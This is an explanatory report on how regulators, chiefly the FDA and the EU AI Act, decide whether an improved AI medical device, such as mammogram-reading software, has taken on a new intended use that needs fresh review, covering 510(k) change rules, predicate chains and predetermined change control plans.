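# When a capability improvement becomes a new purpose that needs fresh review

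## Intended use, capability and review

In many fields, a company may sell a product only after someone has reviewed it for a stated purpose. The review covers one version and the evidence about it, which together form the baseline for judging later versions. As developers improve the product, it can end up doing a different job from the one reviewers assessed. Regulators and AI developers therefore need a way to decide whether an improved version still counts as the product that passed review.

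In a hypothetical case, a company sells software that flags suspicious mammograms. A radiologist reads every scan and uses the flags to decide which to open first. The company then retrains the software, which makes it much more accurate, and the hospital begins to let it read scans alone. The software still takes in an image and labels it suspicious or not suspicious, but it now makes the final decision for some patients. Staff rely on its results where they used to check them, and its mistakes do more harm.

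In a made-up example, 50 women in a screening round have cancer. The old version of the software flags 45 of them, and the radiologist confirms all 45. She also reads the 5 scans it missed and catches 4, so one cancer goes unnoticed. The new version flags 48, but nobody reads the 2 scans it misses, so two cancers go unnoticed. The number of missed cancers has doubled even though the software's hit rate has risen from 90 to 96 per cent. With other figures, the new version would lead to fewer missed cancers, so we cannot judge from accuracy alone whether the change is safe.

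A real product came close to this in September 2026. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that Vara, a Berlin company, had obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. Anything not clearly normal still goes to at least one radiologist. Most European screening programmes have two readers look at each mammogram, and Vara estimates that about 97 per cent turn out to be normal, according to Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026). Older tools marked suspicious areas or added a risk score, and a doctor did the reading. Vara gives more credit to a safety layer around the model than to the model, which fits the invented case's point that a product needs more than accuracy to take over a role.

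US law defines one class of scan software by its role. The regulation on radiology triage software, reproduced by FindLaw, describes a device that alerts clinicians to urgent images, does not remove cases from the reading queue, and works alongside the standard of care, which "remains the default option for all cases". According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) product entry, the device provides no output from its image analysis other than triage and notification. Neither description depends on accuracy, so a version that removes normal scans from the queue no longer fits the class, however well it performs.

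### Intended use and intended purpose

In the United States, the FDA reviews a device against its intended use. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, whose current text appears in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines this as the "objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling" of the product. Objective intent is intent that an outsider can establish from evidence, including labels, advertisements, spoken or written statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. The intended use can also change after the first sale, and a distributor who intends the product for a new use must supply labelling to match.

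The maker's own claims used to carry more weight. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), a commentary by the law firm Sidley, traces the shift to a change of verb. The maker's expressions "determined" objective intent under the earlier wording, but the 2021 rule makes them one of the things that may show it. The FDA may now consider any relevant evidence, direct or circumstantial, and does not need a promotional claim.

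The FDA does not treat a firm as intending an unapproved use solely because the firm knows that health care providers use its authorised device that way. So if radiologists using the scan software decide on their own to stop opening unflagged scans, the company's knowledge of this does not by itself create a new intended use. But if the company removes the screen on which a radiologist confirms a normal result, that design choice is evidence of a new intended use, regardless of the label.

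The kind of evidence also depends on what the FDA is deciding. Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a notification in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. When the FDA assesses equivalence, it takes the intended use from the proposed labelling. A footnote in the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains that the agency may also consider other evidence when it decides whether a maker has made a major change to an existing device's intended use.

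The European definition relies on a narrower range of evidence. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends an AI system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for this is what the provider states in the instructions for use, sales and promotional material, and technical documentation. Unlike the American definition, it does not mention design and circumstances. The Act deals separately with departures from the instructions as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. If radiologists stopped checking scans despite instructions to read every one, that would probably count as reasonably foreseeable misuse.

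### Indications for use, and capability

American device law distinguishes a device's intended use from its indications for use, though people often confuse the two. In 2014 guidance on the 510(k) programme, the FDA defined intended use as the general purpose or function of a device. The indications for use are the disease or condition that the device will diagnose, treat, prevent, cure or mitigate, and the patients it is for. The intended use encompasses the indications. For the scan software, the intended use might be to prioritise images for a radiologist, and the indication might be suspected breast cancer in women over 50 who attend screening. Extending it to women over 40 changes the indication and may well require a new clearance, but the intended use can stay the same.

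A new indication sometimes creates a new intended use. Under the 2014 guidance, this happens when the difference in indications may affect safety or effectiveness and a comparison with the older device is not enough to evaluate that difference. Such findings are uncommon, accounting for roughly a tenth of the decisions in which the agency refuses to find two devices equivalent.

Several of the FDA's older decisions concern products whose basic function stayed the same while their use changed. The FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) describes diagnostic ultrasound that the agency had cleared for evaluating soft tissue. A maker could rely on that clearance to label the device for distinguishing small structures such as tendons and nerves, but not for telling benign from malignant breast lesions, because a false negative might lead a doctor to postpone a biopsy. Makers who proposed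 surgical suction devices for liposuction likewise could not rely on the devices' earlier clearance for removing fluid and tissue during operations. Suction would now be the purpose of the surgery rather than an aid to it, and large numbers of healthy patients would undergo it. The agency also judged a blood test for a rare clotting deficiency to be a different product when it was labelled as a predictor of stroke in people without symptoms.

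Capability, unlike either term, means what a system can do, whether or not anyone sells it or labels it for that. Software trained on mammograms might also detect calcified arteries. If the company neither designs nor offers it for that, the software has a capability with no matching intended use. The EU AI Act defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so performance has no meaning under the Act until someone has stated a purpose. The Act's list of definitions has no general entry for capability. The closest is "high-impact capabilities", which a model has if it can do at least as much as the leading general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. This definition compares models with one another without referring to their purpose.

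### From better performance to a new use

The clearest official account of how an improvement becomes a change of use is the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, from April 2019. The agency issued it as a discussion paper, short even of draft guidance, so it binds nobody. It sorts changes to AI-based medical software into three types:

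- Performance: the software does the same job better, for instance after retraining on more data of the same kind.
- Inputs: the software accepts new data, such as images from another manufacturer's scanner, or oxygen readings in addition to heart rate.
- Intended use: the software's output carries more weight in the medical decision, or the maker claims a new disease or a new group of patients.

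The FDA borrowed a grid for rating how much an output matters from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators align their rules. The grid's risk categories depend on what the information is for and how serious the patient's situation is, and Category IV is the riskiest.

| Patient's situation | Informs care | Drives care | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
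| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

The scan software starts in the middle column because the radiologist uses its flags to guide their work. Once it reads scans on its own, it belongs in the right-hand column. The paper is not quite consistent about how grave a possible cancer is. It calls the diagnosis of melanoma critical but places an app that helps dermatologists judge skin lesions in the serious row. The scan software moves up one category whether a possible cancer is treated as critical or serious.

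The FDA distinguishes changes in performance from changes in intended use. Its example of a performance change is greater sensitivity in detecting suspicious breast lesions on mammograms, with no change in what the maker claims. Its example of a change in intended use is a confidence score that goes from being an aid in diagnosis to being a definitive diagnosis. The agency also notes that the types overlap, and that a gain in clinical performance may affect the intended use.

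In the scan example, greater accuracy leads to a new purpose by changing how people use the software. While the error rate is high, a hospital can treat the software's verdict only as advice. When errors become rare, reading every scan a second time starts to look like wasted work, and staff read the unflagged scans more quickly or skip them. The company sees a selling point and rewrites the label. By then the third type of change has plainly happened, though the last change to the algorithm was of the first type. The software's role may have changed in practice some months before the company rewrote the label.

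In two of the paper's hypothetical cases, improved software gains a new use, and the need for further review depends on whether the maker had planned for that use. In the first, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker retrains it to catch more cases, but sensitivity and false alarms do not change. However, the new version can reach the same sensitivity 15 minutes before the patient becomes unstable, which the old one could not do, and the maker wants to sell it as a predictor. Because the maker had not planned for prediction, the FDA might want to review a revised plan before allowing the change. In the second case, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves urgent films up the radiologist's queue. Better accuracy lets it alert nurses directly in high-confidence cases. The maker had described that step in a plan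 the FDA had already accepted, so the new version could go on sale without further review.

A product's use can also change without any gain in performance. In a third case, the maker of the skin-lesion app wants to offer it directly to patients. The app would analyse lesions as before, but untrained people would act on the result, and the FDA might require a new submission.

The third type covers less than its name suggests. In a footnote, the FDA limits it to changes within the intended use it has already authorised. A maker who goes beyond that use needs a new submission. In the agency's example, an advance plan for software that tracks how scars heal could not cover diagnosing melanoma.

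### Three questions about a new version

A review rule can depend on whether a product's stated purpose, its risk, or the range of things it can do has changed.

Comparing documents is usually enough to answer the first question, so answering it takes little work and the result is fairly predictable, but the maker writes most of the documents. For the scan software, the answer is no at the time of retraining and becomes yes only when the company rewrites the label or redesigns the product around its new role.

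The question about risk covers more changes, and it is harder to answer because it depends on how people use the product as well as on the product itself. Existing law combines the questions of purpose and risk. A US device maker needs a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use, and also for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA counts significant improvements as well as harms, so the retraining might require review even if the label stays the same. The EU AI Act's test of substantial modification likewise covers both the assessed purpose and continued compliance with the Act's requirements.

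The third question does not flag the scan software, because it still reads mammograms as it did before. Software built on general-purpose models seems to have the opposite problem. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a vendor whose software ranks job applicants and who replaces its general-purpose model with a newer one. The stated purpose is still to rank applicants, but the accuracy of the rankings changes significantly, and the newer model may be able to do many things the old one could not, most of them unrelated to recruitment.

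### What each kind of review examines

Reviewers can only notice a change in something they examined the first time. In a 510(k) review, the FDA asks whether the new device has the same intended use as an older one, and whether any significant difference in technology leaves it as safe and effective without raising different questions of safety and effectiveness. Premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices, does not rely on a comparison with an older device, and the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. Both reviews evaluate the device for its intended use, not for everything it might be able to do.

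A conformity assessment under the EU AI Act is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. The provider or an outside body carries it out, depending on the system. CERRE points out that this first assessment becomes the reference point for later changes, which gives providers a reason to consider carefully how broadly they describe their system at the start. There is little practice to learn from yet, because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028.

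Dangerous-capability evaluations start from what a model can do rather than from its intended use. AI developers and outside testers run them on the most capable general-purpose models to find out how much a model could help someone do things like build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The testers try to bring out the most the model can do, whether the developer offers it as a coding assistant or a homework tutor. Some developers repeat the tests when a new model has used much more effective compute, a measure of training computation adjusted for better algorithms. These testers would have little interest in a scan reader that took over from the radiologist, but they would be interested in a chatbot that had become much better at virology, even if its stated purpose had not changed.

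## How the FDA decides that a changed device needs new clearance

A company that changes a medical device already on sale in the United States must work out whether it can ship the new version without notifying the FDA again. For devices that reach the market through a 510(k), 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) (as reproduced by FindLaw) requires a new notification before the company makes a significant change to the device's design, components, method of manufacture or intended use. A change is significant if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or if it is a major change in the intended use.

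The rule covers changes that could have a significant effect, so nobody has to show that the new version has harmed a patient or probably will. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains that if a company's risk assessment finds that such an effect is possible, the company must submit a 510(k) even if the new version then passes all its routine tests. If the tests turn up something unexpected, a company that had decided against submitting must reconsider. When a change needs clearance, the company may not legally sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

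The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "significant" or "major," and the FDA acknowledges that manufacturers have sometimes interpreted these words differently than it does. The agency issued guidance on the subject in 1997 and updated it in October 2017 with two documents, one on changes in general and one on software. The guidance is not binding, so a company may depart from it as long as it obeys the regulation.

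A company compares the changed device with its own device as the FDA last cleared it, not with the version it most recently shipped or the older device to which it once claimed equivalence.

### The questions for a software change

The FDA gives software companies a flowchart with four numbered questions. The outcome "new 510(k)" means only that a submission is likely to be necessary.

The company first asks whether it made the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, as when a patch only closes a security hole. If so, it records the change in its files and does not seek new clearance.

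If the change does more than that, the company asks whether the change only returns the software to the specification of the last cleared version. In one of the FDA's examples, laboratory software misreads a barcode that contains a stray character, reading "12345%678" as "12345". The fault could assign one patient's results to another. But the company needs no new clearance for the repair, because it only makes the software treat invalid characters as the specification already required.

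Two examples show how much this question depends on the device's written specification. In both, a laboratory analyser mixes new records with old ones. In the first, the programmers made a mistake in the code, so the company can fix it and file a note. In the second, the specification itself was wrong, so the company has to change it and then go on to the questions about risk.

Those questions begin with hazards. The FDA expects a submission if three conditions hold together:

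- The change creates or alters a hazard, a hazardous situation or a cause of one.
- The possible harm is serious, meaning an injury that needs professional treatment, permanent impairment or death.
- The last cleared version has no safeguard that already reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

A company will often struggle to argue that the harm is too unlikely to matter. Software tends to fail every time the same conditions arise, so the usual statistics for worn or broken parts do not apply. When nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the FDA tells companies to judge the risk by severity alone.

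In the FDA's example, the maker of a monitor that records electrical activity in the brain and displays two calculated measures adds a third. The intended use stays the same, and the risk that a wrong number could mislead doctors already existed. But an error in the new calculation is a new cause of that risk, and nothing in the cleared version guards against it, so the maker needs a new 510(k). If the maker instead removes one of the original measures because customers don't use it, no new risk arises.

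The company also has to consider the device's safeguards. In two examples, the maker of a surgical robot that stops when its position sensors disagree wants fewer false alarms. It must submit if it does this by letting the instrument tip move further before the robot halts, even though its own analysis finds the wider limit safe. If it instead keeps the old limit and calculates the movement better, it does not have to submit for this reason.

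In another example, closer to the scan-reading software, a program takes over a check from a person. Laboratory staff have been dealing by hand with samples whose identification codes contain invalid characters, and this works adequately. The maker then changes the software so that it detects the bad code, warns the operator and withholds the result. The FDA would want a 510(k) because, if the automatic check failed, the laboratory could lose a patient's results or report the wrong ones.

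The last question on the chart is whether the change could significantly affect clinical functionality, or performance specifications directly associated with the intended use. In one FDA example, a maker makes a laboratory test 20 per cent faster by shortening how long samples react. This could change the results, so the maker must seek new clearance. In another, a maker gains 5 per cent by moving samples to the machine's needle more quickly. The chemistry stays the same, so the maker can file a note instead. In a third, the maker of an intensive care monitor must seek new clearance for a better algorithm for detecting life-threatening heart rhythms, because detecting them is the monitor's purpose. The same reasoning would very probably apply to a mammogram reader retrained to catch more cancers.

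The FDA warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need clearance even if the chart doesn't call for a submission and the performance claims and risks are unchanged, because a rewrite can affect performance indirectly. None of the guidance's examples mentions machine learning, so a company that retrains a neural network has to reason by analogy about whether it has adjusted its algorithm or replaced it.

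### Improvements made on purpose

Under the FDA's general guidance, a company that changes a device with the aim of making it significantly safer or more effective needs a new 510(k) and can skip most of this analysis. The FDA puts this question first in its flowchart. Its examples of such aims are improving clinical outcomes, reducing a known risk and responding to reports of harm.

An improvement can need new clearance because the regulation counts large gains as well as harms, and a company that is trying to produce a large effect can hardly claim that it couldn't happen. Review also makes practical sense because the improvement is at first only the company's claim, and a gain in one respect can bring a loss in another. A heart monitor that catches more dangerous rhythms may also sound more false alarms, and nurses who hear too many may stop reacting.

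The rule puts a burden on safety fixes. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of an infusion pump replaces its single alarm for a blocked line with two, which indicate whether the blockage is upstream or downstream of the pump. The maker needs clearance even for this apparent improvement, because the alarm protects patients from serious harm. The FDA relaxes the rule in some cases. When a company learns of a new group of patients who should not use its device, it may add a warning to the label immediately if the need is urgent, and send the FDA the new label in a 510(k) marked as a change already in effect.

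Much still depends on the word "significantly". A company that regards its retraining as routine maintenance can answer no to the question about intent and move on to the rest of the chart. That answer would be hard to defend, though, if its salespeople were telling hospitals that the new version finds far more cancers.

### From a general use to a specific one

A company can also change a device's label without changing the device. The FDA worries more about changes to the indications for use than about any other label change. Adding a disease or a new group of patients will probably require a 510(k), but dropping one of three cleared indications probably will not. Changes elsewhere in the label can also alter the device's purpose. For example, if the directions change from using the device when symptoms appear to using it daily, its purpose changes from treating a condition to preventing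 one, and healthy people will be using it.

The regulation requires a company to notify the FDA when its device acquires a truly new intended use, but the notification will fail because no older device shares that use. In a 2017 webinar on the guidance, the FDA explained that it therefore refers to changes with a major impact on intended use, including some changes in indications. For a truly new intended use, the company has to use premarket approval or De Novo classification, a route for new kinds of device with no suitable comparison on the market.

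The FDA considers a move from a general use to a specific one among the hardest changes to assess. The company has clearance for a broad use and wants to name one use within it, as with the ultrasound scanner cleared for soft tissue and then proposed for breast lesions. The FDA's 1998 guidance on general and specific uses helps determine whether the named use is eligible for a 510(k) at all. The agency tells companies not to rely on that guidance alone to justify not submitting a new 510(k). They should instead assess whether naming the use would significantly change the device's risks, for instance by changing who uses it or how often.

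Weaker performance in a new use is enough to require new clearance. The FDA gives the example of a radio-frequency device cleared for mild to moderate wrinkles around the eyes. Its maker wants to add severe wrinkles on the upper chest and finds no new danger, but must still seek clearance because the treatment may work much less well there.

A design change can also widen a device's use even if the label stays the same. If a new version makes it more likely that people with less training will use the device, or that patients will use it at home, the company has to consider whether the risks have changed.

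### Software that triages, detects or diagnoses

The FDA puts image-reading software into separate classes based on several of these differences in use. Its *Computer Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* lists these classes with their regulation numbers and treats them separately, even when a company sells a triage tool and a detection tool together.

| Class | Regulation | What the software does |
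|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification | 21 CFR 892.2080 | Alerts clinicians to urgent images |
| Detection | 21 CFR 892.2070 | Marks parts of an image that may be abnormal |
| Diagnosis | 21 CFR 892.2060 | Helps to characterise a lesion as suspicious for cancer |
| Detection and diagnosis | 21 CFR 892.2090 | Combines the two |

The categories differ in what the software shows its user. Triage software may not mark or highlight a location in the image, according to the regulation as reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics. Detection software is meant to do so, according to Innolitics' *MYN · Analyzer, Medical Image*. Diagnostic software also gives the clinician information about the lesion itself. The regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* still leaves decisions about diagnosis and treatment to the clinician.

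A company whose model improves may want to market it for a new purpose. Suppose a triage program flags mammograms as urgent, and its model can also identify the region that triggered the flag. As long as the model often points to the wrong place, the company has good reason to hide the location. Once the model is usually right, radiologists will want to see the location, and drawing a box on the screen takes little engineering. But the box turns the triage product into detection software. If the company then adds a score for how likely the lesion is to be malignant, the software also helps with diagnosis. All three products could use the same trained model, but each new claim would need its own evidence.

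None of these classes is written for software that reads scans without a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* reported that the class for detection software covers programs designed to work with radiologists rather than replace them. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* says that most of the image-reading software the FDA has authorised is for decision support, not primary diagnosis.

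The FDA requires makers of one related class of device, software that guides the taking of medical images, to define "significant" in advance. Under a regulation published in June 2025 and reproduced by eCFR, they must submit with their evidence a protocol that describes how far the specifications or indications could change before safety or effectiveness might be significantly affected.

### Who decides, and who checks

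The company answers all of these questions itself. If it decides that it doesn't need a new 510(k), it keeps a written record of its reasons, which the FDA may never read. In the 2017 webinar, the FDA called this documentation particularly important because no reviewer has seen the change. An FDA investigator can ask for the records. The agency may also learn of the change later, because the company's next 510(k) for the device should describe any earlier changes of the kind that the first 510(k) would have covered.

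Lawyers treat the file note as a defence prepared in advance. Arnall Golden Gregory's *When Is a Software Change Really a Change that Requires FDA Review?*, a commentary on the 2016 draft of the software guidance, advised companies to have someone other than the note's writer check it for points that the FDA or a competitor might attack. The agency can still disagree afterwards, but a careful note written in good faith makes enforcement less likely and perhaps milder. The firm had also seen companies apply for clearance of a new use, fail to get it, and sell the device for that use anyway.

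Because the notes stay in company files, outsiders can count only the improvements that companies submit for review. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*, published in 2023, identified 69 AI devices for triage, detection or diagnosis on the FDA's lists as of June 2022, and eight products that their makers had resubmitted with improvements. Companies therefore do submit some improved versions, but we do not know how many other products improved without a submission.

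When the FDA disagrees with a company's judgement, it can send a warning letter. One letter, quoted by MedTech Intelligence, concerned the Elite Massager Multi-Pro, which the FDA had cleared with six operating modes but the company was selling with eight. The FDA called the two extra modes a major change to the device's intended use, for which the company had no clearance. Most people would call extra modes a design change, since the product was still a massager. One letter doesn't establish how the FDA usually reads the regulation, but it shows that the agency has treated added functions as a new use in at least one case.

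Some companies also advertise more than their clearance documents mention. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, a study by New York University researchers, compared 119 clearances with the corresponding marketing material. The researchers judged 15 devices discrepant, 8 contentious and 96 consistent, according to Mathias (2023) in *Discrepancies in FDA clearance, marketing of AI-, ML-enabled medical devices*. Craven (2023) reported that the mismatch was in companies advertising AI or machine learning that did not appear in the clearance summaries. That makes the study weaker evidence of unreviewed uses, because a company can advertise AI without claiming any new medical use.

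### Drift along chains of comparison

A new 510(k) adds a second comparison, between the changed device and its predicate, the older device to which the company claims equivalence. The predicate may have had a predicate of its own, and so on back through many products from different companies. Small differences between each device and its predicate can add up to a large difference between the newest device and the oldest.

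Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced these chains for AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. In the first generation, more than a third descended from a device without AI. The AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology, and the researchers considered this a safety concern. They found that only a few recalls might have involved the AI components.

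*Beyond the Black Box*, a later study by Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), gives examples of such a change of task. It traces 98 image-reading devices cleared up to October 2023 back through their predicates by hand, using the submission numbers in the FDA's summaries. The 25 devices that diagnose, or both detect and diagnose, all lead back to two ancestors. One is OsteoDetect, which looks for bone fractures. Transpara, which looks for breast lesions on mammograms, was cleared by comparison with OsteoDetect and then became the most common predicate for later breast software. In another branch, the maker of a program for detecting a collapsed lung claimed equivalence to a fracture detector.

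Youssef and colleagues found no such mismatch in the chains for triage software or pure detection software. That result depends on how strictly one defines a match. All 67 triage devices descended from a single product, yet only 31 of them dealt with brain images, so a match in function did not require the same part of the body. If it had, the triage chains would show drift too. A looser standard would match a fracture detector with a breast-lesion detector because both find and assess abnormalities in an image, and the FDA evidently accepted that comparison.

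The most recent of these studies, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), provides less evidence about drift because it did not measure whether the medical task had changed from one device to the next. It examined the 159 AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k)s in 2024. The typical predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, and 91 of the 141 different predicates used AI themselves, so companies are mostly comparing new software with recent software. But a short time between devices does not prevent drift, and may only mean that the chain of predicates grows faster.

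The chains show how much difference the FDA will accept between two "equivalent" products, not that improved products escape review. The FDA examined every device in the chains, and a company that wanted to sell a breast-lesion detector had to submit data on breast lesions, whatever the predicate was designed to detect. The amount of difference the FDA accepts also affects later updates, because each clearance gives a company a new baseline.

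### The case for letting companies judge

In the webinar, the FDA said its policy aims to get modified devices to patients and doctors in good time and to leave enough flexibility for innovation and effective oversight. Almarie and colleagues found that an AI device cleared through a 510(k) in 2024 typically waited 151 days from submission to clearance. If every change needed a new 510(k), a hospital could wait five months for a security patch, and companies would have a reason to put off small repairs. Under the agency's quality rules, companies must still test and approve most design changes, including those that don't need new clearance, and keep records of having done so.

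Critics reply that the manufacturer, which has the most to gain from a quick release, decides first whether a change needs a new submission, and that the review after a submission is not very demanding. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) points out that a 510(k) does not require prospective testing on patients. Clearance certifies that a device is equivalent to its predicate, not that it benefits patients, a complaint repeated in *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026).

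There is little evidence on harm. The 2025 study of recalls found that AI devices with no reported clinical validation had significantly more recalls per device than those with some, according to a summary in *PROACTIVE-AI* (2026). That supports the demand for better evidence at clearance, though companies that skip clinical studies may differ in other ways too. The finding does not show whether unreviewed changes or long predicate chains cause harm. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026) explains that researchers have found this hard to study because the details of each modification are scattered through documents that people had to read by hand.

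Letting a company judge whether its own change needs new clearance seems most justified when the correct result is already on record, as when a repair restores a device to its cleared specification. It is less justified for a retrained model, because the company chooses the test data, decides how large an improvement counts as significant, and may be the only one to see the results.

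## Changes approved in advance and the sum of small updates

A company that expects to keep retraining its software can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for review when it first applies to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make and the tests each new version must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company may make those changes without submitting a new 510(k), as long as it follows the plan and the new version passes the tests.

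In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed approving planned device changes in advance. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised does not need the new 510(k) or premarket approval supplement it would otherwise require. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and notification if the device does not work as intended.

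The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), issued on 4 December 2024, explains what the agency wants to see in such a plan. The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The 2025 edition keeps the same three-part plan and applies to devices that go through the 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval routes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission. Like the rest of the FDA's guidance, it does not bind companies, though section 515C does.

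It is unclear how many devices have a plan. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) puts the number of FDA-authorised AI devices at about 1,600, but that total does not separate devices with plans from those without. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA reported strong interest in plans since 2019 and said most of the submissions with plans it had reviewed were for devices that use machine learning. The agency recommends that each device's public summary describe the planned changes and the tests for them, so researchers could in principle count the plans and compare what they cover.

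### The three parts of a plan

One authorised plan has already led to a published update. The Californian company IMVARIA sells Fibresolve, software that analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease scars the lungs, and even experts struggle to distinguish it from more than 200 related diseases. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024 through the De Novo route, together with a plan for changing it. IMVARIA developed the second version under that plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the company, describe it in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

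In the first part of a plan, the description of modifications, the company lists each change, gives the reasons for it and states the performance it expects. It also states how often it will update the device, whether the updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA advises companies to list only a few specific changes that they can test. In Fibresolve's case, the first version used only CT images, and the change was to add a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out). If any of these three is missing, the software uses the first version.

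The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The company fixes the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. The FDA wants the company to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If the new version fails, the company does not release that version and records the failure.

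The Fibresolve protocol kept the endpoints that the original device had to meet. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies, had to be above 30 per cent. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly rules out, had to be above 80 per cent. The company also had to show statistically that the new version was non-inferior to the first, meaning that any loss on either measure was smaller than 10 percentage points.

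The third part is the impact assessment, where the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change compared with the unmodified device. It also considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For a change like Fibresolve's, an obvious risk is that someone enters the wrong lung measurement. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues do not mention an impact assessment and describe only two core components of the plan, under the names the FDA used in 2019.

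IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The first version identified 34 of the 83 and the second 37. Among the other 217 patients, the first version correctly ruled out 188 and the second 191. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the new version only had to avoid being much worse. Sensitivity rose by an estimated 3.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the second version passed comfortably.

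This test gives limited evidence that the new version is better. Forced vital capacity was missing for 29 of the 300 patients, so for them the second version gave the first version's answer. IMVARIA trained the second version on different people, but it had already used these 300 patients to validate the first, so it knew how its software had performed on them. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the study is not an independent validation. They also make a reasonable case for reusing the patients, since testing both versions on a fixed set of known cases is much cheaper than running a new clinical study for every revision.

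### Which changes belong in a plan

Like the 2019 paper, the 2024 guidance allows changes to performance, to inputs and, in some cases, to use. For example, a company may tailor its software to a subgroup of the patients it already covers, but section 515C requires every change to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA adds that changes should generally stay within the indications for use as well, because it would struggle to judge in advance whether the device would remain safe and effective for a new indication. It allows a few exceptions, such as naming another device that the software can work with.

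The maker of the mammogram software could therefore use a plan to retrain it to find more cancers and to make it work with new scanners, but not to let it read scans without a radiologist, because that would change its intended use. A plan can let a company skip the usual questions about whether a performance gain is significant, but it cannot authorise a new purpose that the gain makes possible.

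The FDA seems to have become stricter about this since 2019, when it wrote that it might want to review a revised plan before the maker of the intensive care alarm could sell it as a predictor. In the 2024 version of the example, the plan covers only changes that reduce false alarms without lowering sensitivity, and the company needs a new submission before it can advertise prediction. In the feeding-tube example, the plan now covers higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines, but no longer covers alerting nurses directly. The company also wants the software to detect collapsed lungs. The software does this as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes, but the company must make a new submission because its plan did not mention collapsed lungs.

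A company can need a new submission even for a change listed in its plan. In another of the FDA's examples, a company carries out planned retraining of software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular disorder. It then has to use a different standard for deciding which settings were correct, so it needs a new submission. A significant change outside the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", the legal terms for a product that the company may not sell, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself will usually require a submission too.

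The FDA will consider plans in which software retrains itself, and suggests that companies set firm limits on how far it can change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a review that treats the 2025 guidance as current, cautions that a plan does not allow software to learn by itself, or a company to replace its model, without restriction. The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a provider defines at the first assessment, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

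Plans are harder to apply when a device relies on another company's general-purpose model, because the supplier may change that model on its own schedule. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, including how companies should monitor them after release. According to the law firm Katten, this monitoring may cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own. Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's discussion paper is not even draft guidance. The paper contains 26 questions, including some about files on these underlying models and some about AI agents.

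### How small losses add up

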